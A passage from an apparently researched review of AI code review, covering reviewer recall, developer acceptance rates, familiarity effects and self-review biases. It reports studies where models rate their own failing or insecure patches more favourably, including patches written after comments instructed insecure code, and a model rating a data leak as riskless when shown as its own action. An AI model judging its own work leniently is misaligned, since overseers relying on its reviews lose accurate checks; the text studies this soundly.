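They also tested four of the models on 800 changes from two large private repositories, where recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in these repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This difference explained only a fifth of the fall. Some of the rest may be because the private code requires specialist knowledge that was not in the models' training data.

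AI reviewers also often miss a bug after opening the file that contains it. Six of the stronger models opened that file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about 24% of reviews, the model commented on the right file but not on the bug, which accounts for more than half of the misses.

Code comments and pull request descriptions sometimes misled the models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved it. A model that treats the description as evidence that the code works will miss faults visible in the code.

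Giving AI reviewers more context can make them detect fewer issues. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave eight models 350 pull requests with varying amounts of surrounding code. With only the diff, the models detected between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and they detected fewer with each addition of context. At OpenAI, by contrast, access to the whole repository helped. The results probably differ because an agent with access to a repository can look up what it needs, while Kumar's models received a fixed package of text, relevant or not.

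Some misses are due to flaws in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs in their benchmark by hand and judged that three were either not real defects or impossible to detect from the available material.

### How often developers act on AI comments

Developers' responses also provide evidence about false alarms, but the published rates range from 17% to 73%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

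| Study | What counts as acting on a comment | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code enters the project | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer replies and accepts the comment | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% |

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest measure, whether developers adopted a reviewer's code suggestions. In 300 open-source projects up to November 2025, developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

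Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a widely used review product, up to September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the 31,073 comments that had received a reply, which were fewer than a tenth of the total. Developers who didn't reply may have fixed the fault or ignored the comment, so the rejection rate for all comments may be quite different.

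*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest measure, whether people marked a comment as resolved. The study examined 54,713 AI comments in Python projects, and people marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so these rates are upper limits on how often the comments led to a repair.

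In Lin and colleagues' data, 42% of rejected comments were valid, but the developer chose not to act on them, for instance because the code was only a prototype. Invalid comments made up about a third of all comments with replies. The tools in these studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates probably understate how useful current reviewers are.

The causes of false alarms only partly fit the prediction. Of the comments that reported nonexistent faults, 43% came from a poor understanding of the system's overall design, and 10% from not seeing code in other files. Missing knowledge can therefore make a reviewer report imaginary faults as well as overlook real ones. But in another 43%, CodeRabbit had misread the code under review.

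### Human and AI reviewers compared

Few studies have given the same defects to people and to current models, so most of this comparison combines separate experiments.

| Type of defect | Human reviewers | AI reviewers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fault in the lines shown | Find most easily, but miss some | Catch about 99% in short programs and do better on visible bugs in real changes | Held |
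| Fault triggered by an unusual input | Often miss | Often find in short programs and report frequently in repositories | Held |
| Missing code | Probably find hard | Report relatively few missing cases | Unclear |
| Fault that depends on other files or project rules | Tend to miss | Find less often than visible faults | Held |
| Fault that appears only when the program runs | Seldom find by reading | Report few, and seldom run the code | Held |
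| Maintainability defect | Raise often, but miss most planted ones | Raise less often | Failed |

The most useful difference between models and people is that models can find faults involving unusual inputs that people often miss. Most developers overlooked the holiday system's failure to reject a negative number of days. Many of the faults that Farrag's models exposed in supposedly correct programs also involved unusual inputs, such as a number too large for the program to store or a negative number in a remainder calculation.

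Paina and colleagues found a similar tendency in whole repositories. They compared the bugs that models reported with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over 18 months. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' reports but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Failure to handle an extreme or empty value made up 13.9% of the reports and 9.1% of the fixes.

The same comparison suggests that models are weaker at finding missing code. Missing branches for types of input the program should support made up 18.0% of the maintainers' fixes but only 7.7% of the models' reports. Bugs that appear only in particular environments made up 10.8% of the fixes and 4.7% of the reports. These are shares of what each group found, so they don't measure recall. Maintainers also learn of many bugs from users, which would raise the share of missing features and environment-dependent bugs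 in their fixes relative to bugs that can be found by reading the code.

Agents could overcome one limitation of human reviewers by running the program, but they seldom do. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents spent 8% of their steps running code and 75% reading and searching. Running code could help, as when Claude Opus 5 installed the tools needed to build one program and proved that a required file was missing from the result, which would have been hard to establish by reading alone.

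The prediction fails most clearly for maintainability problems. Poor names and duplicated code are visible in the diff, so models should notice them, but about 76% of CodeRabbit's comments concerned functional defects and 24% maintainability, almost exactly the reverse of the human proportions. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a maintainability problem were 2.7 times higher for human reviewers than for agents.

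That second result partly reflects how the data were collected. Users rarely file bug reports about maintainability problems, so such a problem would usually enter the collection only if a human reviewer had already caught it. The proportions also depend on how a company sets up its product. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, but only 18% of Copilot's did, and Copilot commented more often on documentation and alternative solutions. AI reviewers may therefore neglect maintainability because they are instructed to look for bugs. None of these studies planted maintainability defects, so it is unknown how many a model would find if asked.

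Models also seem to do better than people on serious bugs. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, with repeated self-criticism, found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs in CR-Bench-v2, but only about a quarter of the medium ones. In Yang and colleagues' data, human reviewers' odds of catching a severe bug were less than half those of agents. The way they collected the bugs probably exaggerates this gap, because users are more likely to report a severe bug that escaped review than a trivial one.

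## How familiarity with the code and its author changes a review

A reviewer may be familiar with the code being changed, its author, or both. Someone who has worked on the online shop's pricing code knows that postage is free from exactly €50, and can see that "more than 50" is wrong. Someone who has only worked with the author knows that she is usually careful, and so expects few mistakes. The reviewer can't tell from that whether this line is correct, but the expectation may affect how closely they read it.

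In most teams, the people who know the code also know its author, so the effects of the two kinds of familiarity are hard to separate in records of ordinary reviews. Experiments can separate them by hiding or changing the author's name while keeping the code the same.

### Reviewers who know the code

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird examined about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They first asked seven developers to rate comments on their own changes, then classified 844 more comments by hand. They used these examples to build a program to classify comments as useful or not, based mainly on whether the code's author later changed code within a line of the comment. In tests, the program misclassified about 17% of comments.

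When reviewers commented on a file they had never reviewed before, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% when they had reviewed it before. The share rose with each earlier review up to about the fifth, then levelled off. Having edited the file added only 1 to 11 percentage points, and reviewers who had edited it ten times did no better than those who had edited it once.

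The definition of "useful" exaggerates the gap. Newcomers ask questions to understand the code, and the developers interviewed considered these questions not useful because they don't improve it. A newcomer who found the same faults as an experienced reviewer but also asked ten questions would score lower. Bosu and colleagues suggest that newcomers also make wrong assumptions about the design and so report false problems, which would be a real disadvantage.

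In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues studied defects instead of comments. They used six releases of two open-source systems, Qt (a toolkit for building applications) and OpenStack (which runs cloud computing services). For each module (a directory of code), they identified who had written and reviewed its changes in the six months before release. They classed a person as inexperienced in a module if that person had done at most 5% of the writing and at most 5% of the reviewing. They then checked whether developers fixed a defect in the module in the two months after release.

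In five of the six releases, modules with a larger share of inexperienced contributors were more likely to have defects, even after the researchers allowed for the module's size and how much it had changed. In four releases, modules with more people who had written little but reviewed a lot were less likely to have defects. This fits the Microsoft result that earlier reviewing mattered more than earlier editing.

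Under the 5% threshold, however, a module with many contributors will have many "inexperienced" ones, whatever they know. Fewer than 20 people can each have written more than 5% of its changes, and the same limit applies to reviewing. Thongtanunam and colleagues found that the number of contributors was closely correlated with their measure, and they left that number out of their statistical models. The extra defects could therefore come from having many contributors rather than from their lack of knowledge. They could also come from inexperienced authors rather than inexperienced reviewers, since the measure covers both.

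Neither study assigned reviewers at random, and neither did the one that linked reviewer experience with missed bugs at Mozilla. Experienced reviewers may get different changes to review than newcomers do, and a module may draw in outsiders because it already has problems. To show that knowing the code leads reviewers to find more defects, an experimenter would have to plant defects and assign reviewers at random to familiar and unfamiliar code. The causal claim is still plausible, because all three studies found effects in the same direction using different measures, and because the defects reviewers tend to miss are often ones they can't see without knowing the surrounding code.

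### Reviewers who know the author

At Microsoft, comments from reviewers outside the author's team were slightly more likely to be useful than comments from teammates in all five projects, but the difference was under 1.5 percentage points in four of them. This suggests that knowing the author does not make a large difference.

Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested the effect directly at Google in 2019 (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). They gave volunteers a browser extension that removed the author's name from the review tool and its emails. In this group, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 reviews. A control group of 95 engineers, who could see the names, reported on 1,935.

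Even with the author's name removed, reviewers in ordinary reviews identified the author correctly 77% of the time, usually from the part of the code that had changed or the nature of the change. They did so only 5% of the time in what Google calls readability reviews, in which a randomly chosen engineer checks that the code follows good practice for its programming language.

During the experiment, hiding the author's name had no significant effect on how long reviewers spent on a change, which was typically 4.4 minutes with names hidden and 4.5 with names visible. Engineers were also no more likely to undo a change later if its reviewer had not seen the author's name.

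These null results are weak evidence about true anonymity, because the reviewers usually knew whose code they were reading. Murphy-Hill and colleagues chose not to compare reviews where the reviewer could guess the author with reviews where they couldn't, because the two groups differed in other ways. Counting undone changes is also a crude way to measure quality, since many defects never lead anyone to undo a change.

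The extension had a button that revealed the author, but reviewers pressed it in fewer than 1% of reviews. Some of their reasons show that an author's name can give reviewers useful information as well as shape their expectations. A few reviewers needed to know whether the author had permission to make the change, or how much the author already understood about the code.

Researchers can avoid the guessing problem by inventing the author. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 37 computer science students 60 real changes from open-source projects. Before each change, the students spent five seconds looking at its supposed author, shown as a photograph of a woman or a man, or a picture of a computer that stood for an automated repair tool. They then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change while lying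 in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes. People had in fact written all 60 changes, and two groups of students saw the same changes attributed to different authors.

The students accepted 84.4% of the changes labelled as a woman's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 78.0% of those labelled as a machine's. These differences are small, and with about 570 decisions per label, the gap between men and machines could easily be chance. The label had no significant effect on overall eye movements in the 24 students with usable recordings. When students later compared the "man" and "machine" changes, they made 23 remarks describing the "machine" changes as worse and 8 describing them as better. The researchers had planted no defects, so the experiment can't show whether any label led to better decisions.

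Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested the same idea with professionals and present-day AI. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels described the author as a beginner or a principal engineer and stated whether the author had used AI.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it. The overall difference was small, about 0.15 standard deviations. They wrote about as many comments either way, which suggests that the author's job title affected their opinion of the code more than their effort in examining it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler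 and colleagues did not analyse how many of them the engineers found.

The null result for AI may not hold elsewhere. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and some may have overlooked the label, which was in a short message accompanying the code. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

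Bias about the author also appears to affect real reviews. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that the resistance authors met at Google varied with all four characteristics in the title. Because records of real reviews can't hold the code constant, Butler and colleagues combined their experimental result with an analysis of over two million Google reviews, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance than junior ones. They estimate that bias could explain about a third of that difference. The estimate is rough because it compares ratings in an experiment with behaviour at work.

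Labelling code as AI-written can also change how long reviewers look at it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python code that people had written. Some passages were labelled as written by a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at these passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, a sign of how thoroughly people read, did not change. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, so the extra time may reflect the added information rather than distrust of AI.

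These experiments show that expectations can slightly shift people's opinions of code, which matters most when the decision to approve or reject a change is close. None of them measured whether reviewers found fewer planted defects when they trusted the author more.

### What an AI reviewer knows before it starts

A model normally starts a session with no memory of the project or the people who work on it. Its familiarity with the code comes from the material it receives, whatever it can look up, and, if the project is public, anything it learned about it in training.

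Author bias is easier to prevent with a model than it was at Google, because an operator can delete the author's name from the input and the model has no memory of a planning meeting where someone mentioned who was doing the work. But other information can still create expectations, as the misleading description of the Selenium change did. A model may also judge code differently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The human experiments can't predict how strong such effects are in models, because models may not defer to seniority as people do.

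The prediction is clearer for knowledge of the code. If experienced reviewers do better because they have more information, giving a model the same information should help it find defects that aren't visible in the diff. It should also reduce false alarms, because a model that doesn't know the design has the same problem as a newcomer at Microsoft.

### Experiments that vary the context

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on 200 pull requests from 50 open-source projects. Experienced engineers checked all 1,505 known issues on its list and recorded how much context a reviewer would need to raise each one. The diff was enough for 754 issues, 518 required the rest of the file, and 233 required other files or information about the pull request. Context beyond the diff could therefore help with about half of the issues.

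Five models reviewed the changes in four ways. In the first, they had only the diff and the pull request's title and description. In the next two, a search program added three passages of code from the repository, chosen in one for sharing words with the change and in the other for having a similar meaning. In the fourth, each model worked as an agent in Claude Code and could search the repository. In the table, precision means the share of a model's comments that matched a known issue.

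| Recall / precision | Diff and description | With three passages similar in meaning | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% / 8.7% | 42.9% / 8.0% | 10.1% / 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1% / 7.0% | 47.2% / 6.7% | 3.0% / 9.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.5% / 5.6% | 36.4% / 5.1% | 4.8% / 11.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 27.6% / 11.3% | 27.0% / 11.0% | 4.7% / 11.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 27.4% / 9.4% | 24.3% / 10.2% | 4.4% / 15.3% |

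Passages similar in meaning made almost no difference, except that Qwen's recall fell by three percentage points. The table omits the results for passages chosen for shared words because the published figures seem to be listed under the wrong models. Each model's figures closely match a different model's figures without extra passages, which would explain why Qwen's recall appears to jump to 45.9%. If the figures are matched that way, no model's recall changed by more than 1.3 percentage points. Retrieval probably helped so little because both searches looked for code resembling the change, and the code that a change breaks need not resemble it. A new discount rule might break the postage calculation even if the two share no variable names.

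Working as an agent changed the results far more. Going by its figures, Claude wrote about 7,400 comments without extra context, and about 645 of them matched a known issue. As an agent, it wrote about 380, and about 152 matched. Unmatched comments fell from about ten to one and a half per issue found, but Claude found less than a quarter as many issues. GPT-5.2 lost nearly all its recall and gained only three percentage points of precision.

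These figures don't isolate the effect of context, because the agents also commented much less readily, writing between a sixth and a twentieth as many comments as the same models did without context. Some comments that matched no known issue may also have been correct, and the tested models had helped to propose most of the known issues. Letting a model search evidently doesn't always lead to low recall, since the best agents in Yang and colleagues' later experiment found most of the known bugs.

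A similar caution applies to Kumar's experiment, in which every model detected fewer issues each time context was added. The "diff only" version already included a short summary of the change. The fuller versions added notes on how the surrounding code behaves, and the last also included outlines of the tests. Detection fell most for issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, even though the added material should have made those issues easier to find.

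Kumar's explanation is that long inputs dilute a model's attention. But the fullest version had only about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 2,000 in the shortest. Current models handle far longer inputs, so the choice and arrangement of the material seem a more likely cause than its length. Added context could also bring little overall gain, because in about two thirds of the pull requests the issues were visible in the changed lines.

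Well-chosen context can help, though the measured gain is modest. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) compares several kinds of context for changes to Go code. The best setup combined neighbouring code with similar changes. It raised the share of fixes that exactly matched the real one by 3.8 percentage points when the model listed every issue it saw, but by only 1.2 points when the model named just the main one. A reviewer that may raise only one issue probably has less use for extra facts.

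Some teams try to give models lasting familiarity with a project by keeping a file of notes in the repository for agents to read. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tests such files on agents that write code, not on reviewers. Notes written by a model raised the cost without significantly improving results. Notes written by the project's developers improved results by 2.4% on average, which could be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%. The agents also generally took more steps to reach a relevant file with notes than without. If the same holds for review, a page of general notes is a poor substitute for having reviewed a file five times.

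An experienced reviewer remembers the one rule that a change breaks and ignores the rest of what they know about the project. The prediction that extra context helps a model therefore holds only if the context contains that rule and the model recognises that the rule matters. Access to the whole repository makes it more likely that the model has the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will recognise the rule's importance, since agents often open the right file and still miss the bug.

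The requirement may be the most valuable context for a reviewer, but none of these experiments compared a model's reviews with and without it. Models did very well on short programs that came with a full specification, although those programs were also much simpler than real changes, so the specification or the simplicity could explain the result. A team could separate these explanations by planting faults like the one in the postage rule and having the same model review each change twice in fresh sessions, once with the shop's written rule and once without it.

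## What happens when a model reviews its own work

Human teams have several reasons for not letting authors review their own changes. Suppose the programmer who wrote "more than 50" in the postage rule rereads her code. She remembers meaning "50 or more", so she may see that instead of what she typed. She has also already decided that the line is right, so she is less inclined to question it. And if she misunderstood the rule, rereading the code won't reveal the fault. A colleague doesn't share her memories or commitments, and may understand the rule correctly.

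*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people put more into a failing plan if they started it themselves, and view an option more favourably once they have chosen it.

Unlike a person, a model can review its own code with no memory of writing it, because in a *fresh session* (a new conversation) it sees the code but not the exchange that produced it. Song (2026) argues in *Cross-Context Review* that review in a different session can therefore help a model in the way that review by a different person helps a human author. But the model still has the same knowledge and habits it had when it wrote the code.

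A model could overlook faults in its own code for at least three reasons. It may rate code more highly when the code is in its usual style. It may review code less strictly when the conversation shows that code as its own earlier work. Or it may lack the knowledge that would have prevented the fault. If these explanations are right, a different remedy should work for each.

| Why the model misses the fault | Fresh session | Fresh session with restyled code | Model from another developer |
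|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers its own style | No help | Should help | Should help |
| The code appears as its own earlier work | Should help | Should help | Should help |
| It lacks the necessary knowledge | No help | No help | Helps if the other model has the knowledge |

### Preference for the model's own style

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other output of equal quality. Researchers who used models to score benchmarks had already noticed it, but later work usually builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries they hadn't written. All three favoured their own. GPT-4 also correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise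 their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries increased along with their ability to recognise them.

A model that prefers its own work isn't biased if that work is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to early measurements, since a strong model compared with a much weaker one may be right to choose its own answer every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the preference was justified. Models still favoured some of their own wrong answers, particularly on problems they were bad at solving. Some apparent favouritism may therefore occur because the model doesn't know the right answer.

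Models barely recognise their own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models short Python programs one at a time and asked them whether they had written each one. The models' accuracy, averaged over their own programs and other models', was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 never claimed a program as its own. When the models had to choose between two programs, most of them tended to claim the longer and better documented one, whichever model had written it.

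Barkhordar and Thapa also asked models which of two programs was better, without saying which model had written each. They tested four pairs of models and found one clear case of self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same programs, chose Haiku's 63.4% of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed comments and type annotations and replaced the local variable names. Haiku also favoured documented programs when neither was its own, so it probably chose its own programs more for their documentation than because it had written them.

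*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a similar result for two Llama models. Changing a program's style but not its behaviour made the models worse at recognising their own code and better at judging it.

These programs were much shorter than a typical change, and most of the models were small. GPT-4 was the best of the three at recognising its own summaries, so stronger models might recognise more of their own code too. But a code reviewer normally looks for faults in a single change, with no rival version to compare, so style preference is probably a minor problem.

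### Code from earlier in the conversation

Khullar and colleagues studied a different bias by keeping the code the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. The user and the model take alternating *turns*, and code can appear in the user's turn, as material for the model to examine, or in the model's turn, as something the model has produced.

The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, and selected ones that a weaker model had failed. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each received a description of the problem with the relevant files, and wrote a *patch*, a set of edits meant to solve it. The benchmark's tests then established whether the patch worked. Each model rated the correctness of its own patches in three arrangements:

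- **New conversation:** the patch appears in the user's turn as a proposed solution.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers used *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1, and a rater that guesses scores 0.5.

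| Where GPT-5 saw its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |

GPT-5 evidently knew enough to spot its failing patches, since it did so almost perfectly in a new conversation. Its ratings of failing patches rose when the patches appeared as its own work, while its ratings of working patches rose less. Khullar and colleagues call this *self-attribution bias*. The starting score of 0.99 is much better than AI reviewers' results on real pull requests would suggest, so the failing patches in this set were probably easy to recognise, and the drop is more informative than the starting score.

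The bias also affected whether models approved code. In another test, the researchers added comments to the code telling the model to write something insecure, and kept the patches where it did. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. The largest shifts came in a simulation where the model handled a company's email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

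Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference. When the patch was in the user's turn, average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, to another model or to nobody. Moving the patch into a new conversation removes the bias, but deleting a line such as "you wrote this" won't. Developers still have a reason to ask for the review in the same conversation, because a follow-up question is simpler and can be cheaper to run.

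### Why tests on fixed examples hide the bias

Developers usually test a model's code reviewing on a fixed set of patches, because people need to label the patches only once. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss self-attribution bias even if it presents each patch as the model's own earlier reply.

In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the patch, and it often vanished when another model had. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches, even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. From that score, a developer would expect a failing patch to be rated above a passing one in one pair out of 100. If a model then reviewed its own patches in the same format, as GPT-5 did, the figure could be eight or eleven out of 100. If the developer had also set a minimum rating for automatic approval, inflated ratings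 would push some failing patches above that minimum.

The researchers did find some bias with fixed examples when models rated risky actions on a computer, so this rule has exceptions. They also used short exchanges, and the bias may be larger or smaller in an agent session that lasts hours.

A model may find its own coding style familiar, which could explain why having written a patch affects its ratings even when it can't say which code is its own. The author's style is present in the code. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple program to tell two models' solutions apart, and it was right for 74% to 100% of them, depending on the pair. Nobody has yet shown that familiarity causes the effect on ratings.

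### Other comparisons of old and fresh sessions

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect in arithmetic and reasoning problems. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. He then calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

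If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without first reasoning at length.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Training one small model on about 5,300 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

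However, when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason, extra reasoning didn't reliably reduce self-attribution bias. The tasks may explain why this result differs from Tsui's. Tsui's models could correct an error while still working on the answer, which reasoning models learn to do in training, whereas Khullar's models were grading a patch they had already finished.

Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, ten of them Python programs. He then compared the complete reviews the same model wrote with and without the original conversation. Precision is again the share of findings that matched a known error.

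| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |

The fresh session scored significantly higher than a second review in the original session on a measure that combines recall and precision. It also scored higher than a single review in the original session, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Adding the original request did not help, although a short request may leave out the rules that a reviewer most needs.

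Song's result is weaker evidence against fresh sessions than it appears. Song planted the errors, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues often found little bias in that situation. The reviews were also in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh sessions. The scoring program compared all of them with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings from the fresh sessions.

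### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

A model that judges its own work leniently might also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested for this resistance in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* and found no sign of it.

The researchers used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. Four mid-tier models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote drafts. The researchers kept the drafts that broke an instruction and, for each one, found an edit that the checking program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

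Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good fixes, while other models rejected 20.4%. Defensiveness would produce a gap in the opposite direction. The 95% confidence interval for this 5.1-point gap runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writing models to 2.7 points more, so the gap could be due to chance. Guey and Bougault caution that a sample of this size can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

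The interval suggests that the model that wrote the work is at most slightly more reluctant to accept fixes than other models are, but it doesn't account for how strict those other models were. Author models from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of fixes, while the comparison models rejected between 9% and 44%. A strict comparison model makes the author seem more willing to accept fixes than it is. A better test would have the same model judge each fix both in the original conversation and in a new one.

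This result is compatible with self-attribution bias because the tasks are different. The models in Khullar's study had to notice for themselves that a patch was wrong. In Guey and Bougault's test, a program had already found the fault, and the model only had to judge a specific correction. Similarly, someone who misses a typo when rereading their own essay will usually accept the correction when a friend points it out.

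A general tendency to agree could also produce both results. A model that goes along with whatever is in the conversation would approve its own patch when asked to rate it and accept an edit the user proposed. All the edits in the main test were good, so the experiment can't show how often the models would have accepted a bad one.

The two experiments also used different material. Checking whether a text is in capitals is easy, while judging a patch requires working out what the program will do. Repeating the revision test with code and current models would be useful. Until then, the evidence supports looking for faults in a fresh session, but gives no reason to withhold the resulting corrections from the session that wrote the code.

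### Faults the model lacks the knowledge to find

A fresh session can't supply knowledge that the model doesn't have. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or had it and failed to use it.

Larger models seem able to recognize, when reviewing code, many of the security flaws they introduce when writing it. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) collected 89 programs written by five models, each with a security flaw that a mathematical solver had proved exploitable. They gave each program back to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable.

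Asking models to write secure code helped much less, lowering the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%. Asking them to look for security flaws may bring out knowledge that asking for secure code does not. But Blain and Noiseux didn't include any secure programs, so some of the 70 correct answers may come from models that call most code vulnerable. Their company also makes the tool that found the flaws.

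Self-review can improve a model's work even when it misses many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that worked through a command line and could run programs to check their work. The agents checked almost every solution but detected only 61% of the faulty ones, and repaired about half of those they detected. The share of correct solutions still rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete attempt and the final one.

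The benefit varies between models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewing model received a solution to a programming-contest problem and could correct it but not run it. Reviewing its own solutions raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 91.4% because it repaired three solutions and broke three others. Claude may not have known how to fix its remaining failures, in which case further reviews would be unlikely to help.

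### AI reviews of AI code on GitHub

Most AI reviews of AI-written code on GitHub come from the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected 248,641 pull requests with such reviews from January 2024 to April 2026. The product that wrote the code reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 that had both kinds of review. Copilot wrote and reviewed four fifths of the pull requests in the same-product group.

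Three of the four review products with enough data commented more on their own code than on other code. We might expect the opposite if they were lenient towards their own work.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request by other products | Comments per pull request by the same product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% |
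| Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | −2% |

These averages are misleading about the typical pull request. The counts in the two groups overlap heavily, and the higher averages come mostly from a minority of same-product pull requests with very many comments.

The two groups contain different changes, so the extra comments don't show that the reviewers were stricter with their own product's code. Same-product pull requests may be longer, use different programming languages or come from projects with different review settings. Such differences can matter a lot even when a reviewer has no pull requests of its own to favour. CodeRabbit only reviews code, yet 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests suggested restructuring working code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's.

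The extra comments also don't rule out leniency. Suppose Copilot's own pull requests contained twice as many defects as the others it reviewed, and every comment correctly identified one defect. Copilot would then have found a smaller share of the defects in its own pull requests, despite writing 58% more comments on them.

The time before the first review is no better evidence of whether products examine their own code more carefully. The median delay was 4.7 minutes for same-product reviews and 1.2 minutes for cross-product reviews, but Copilot, which is slow to post its first review, dominates the same-product group, and many of that group's records had no usable times.

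## Approval without real scrutiny

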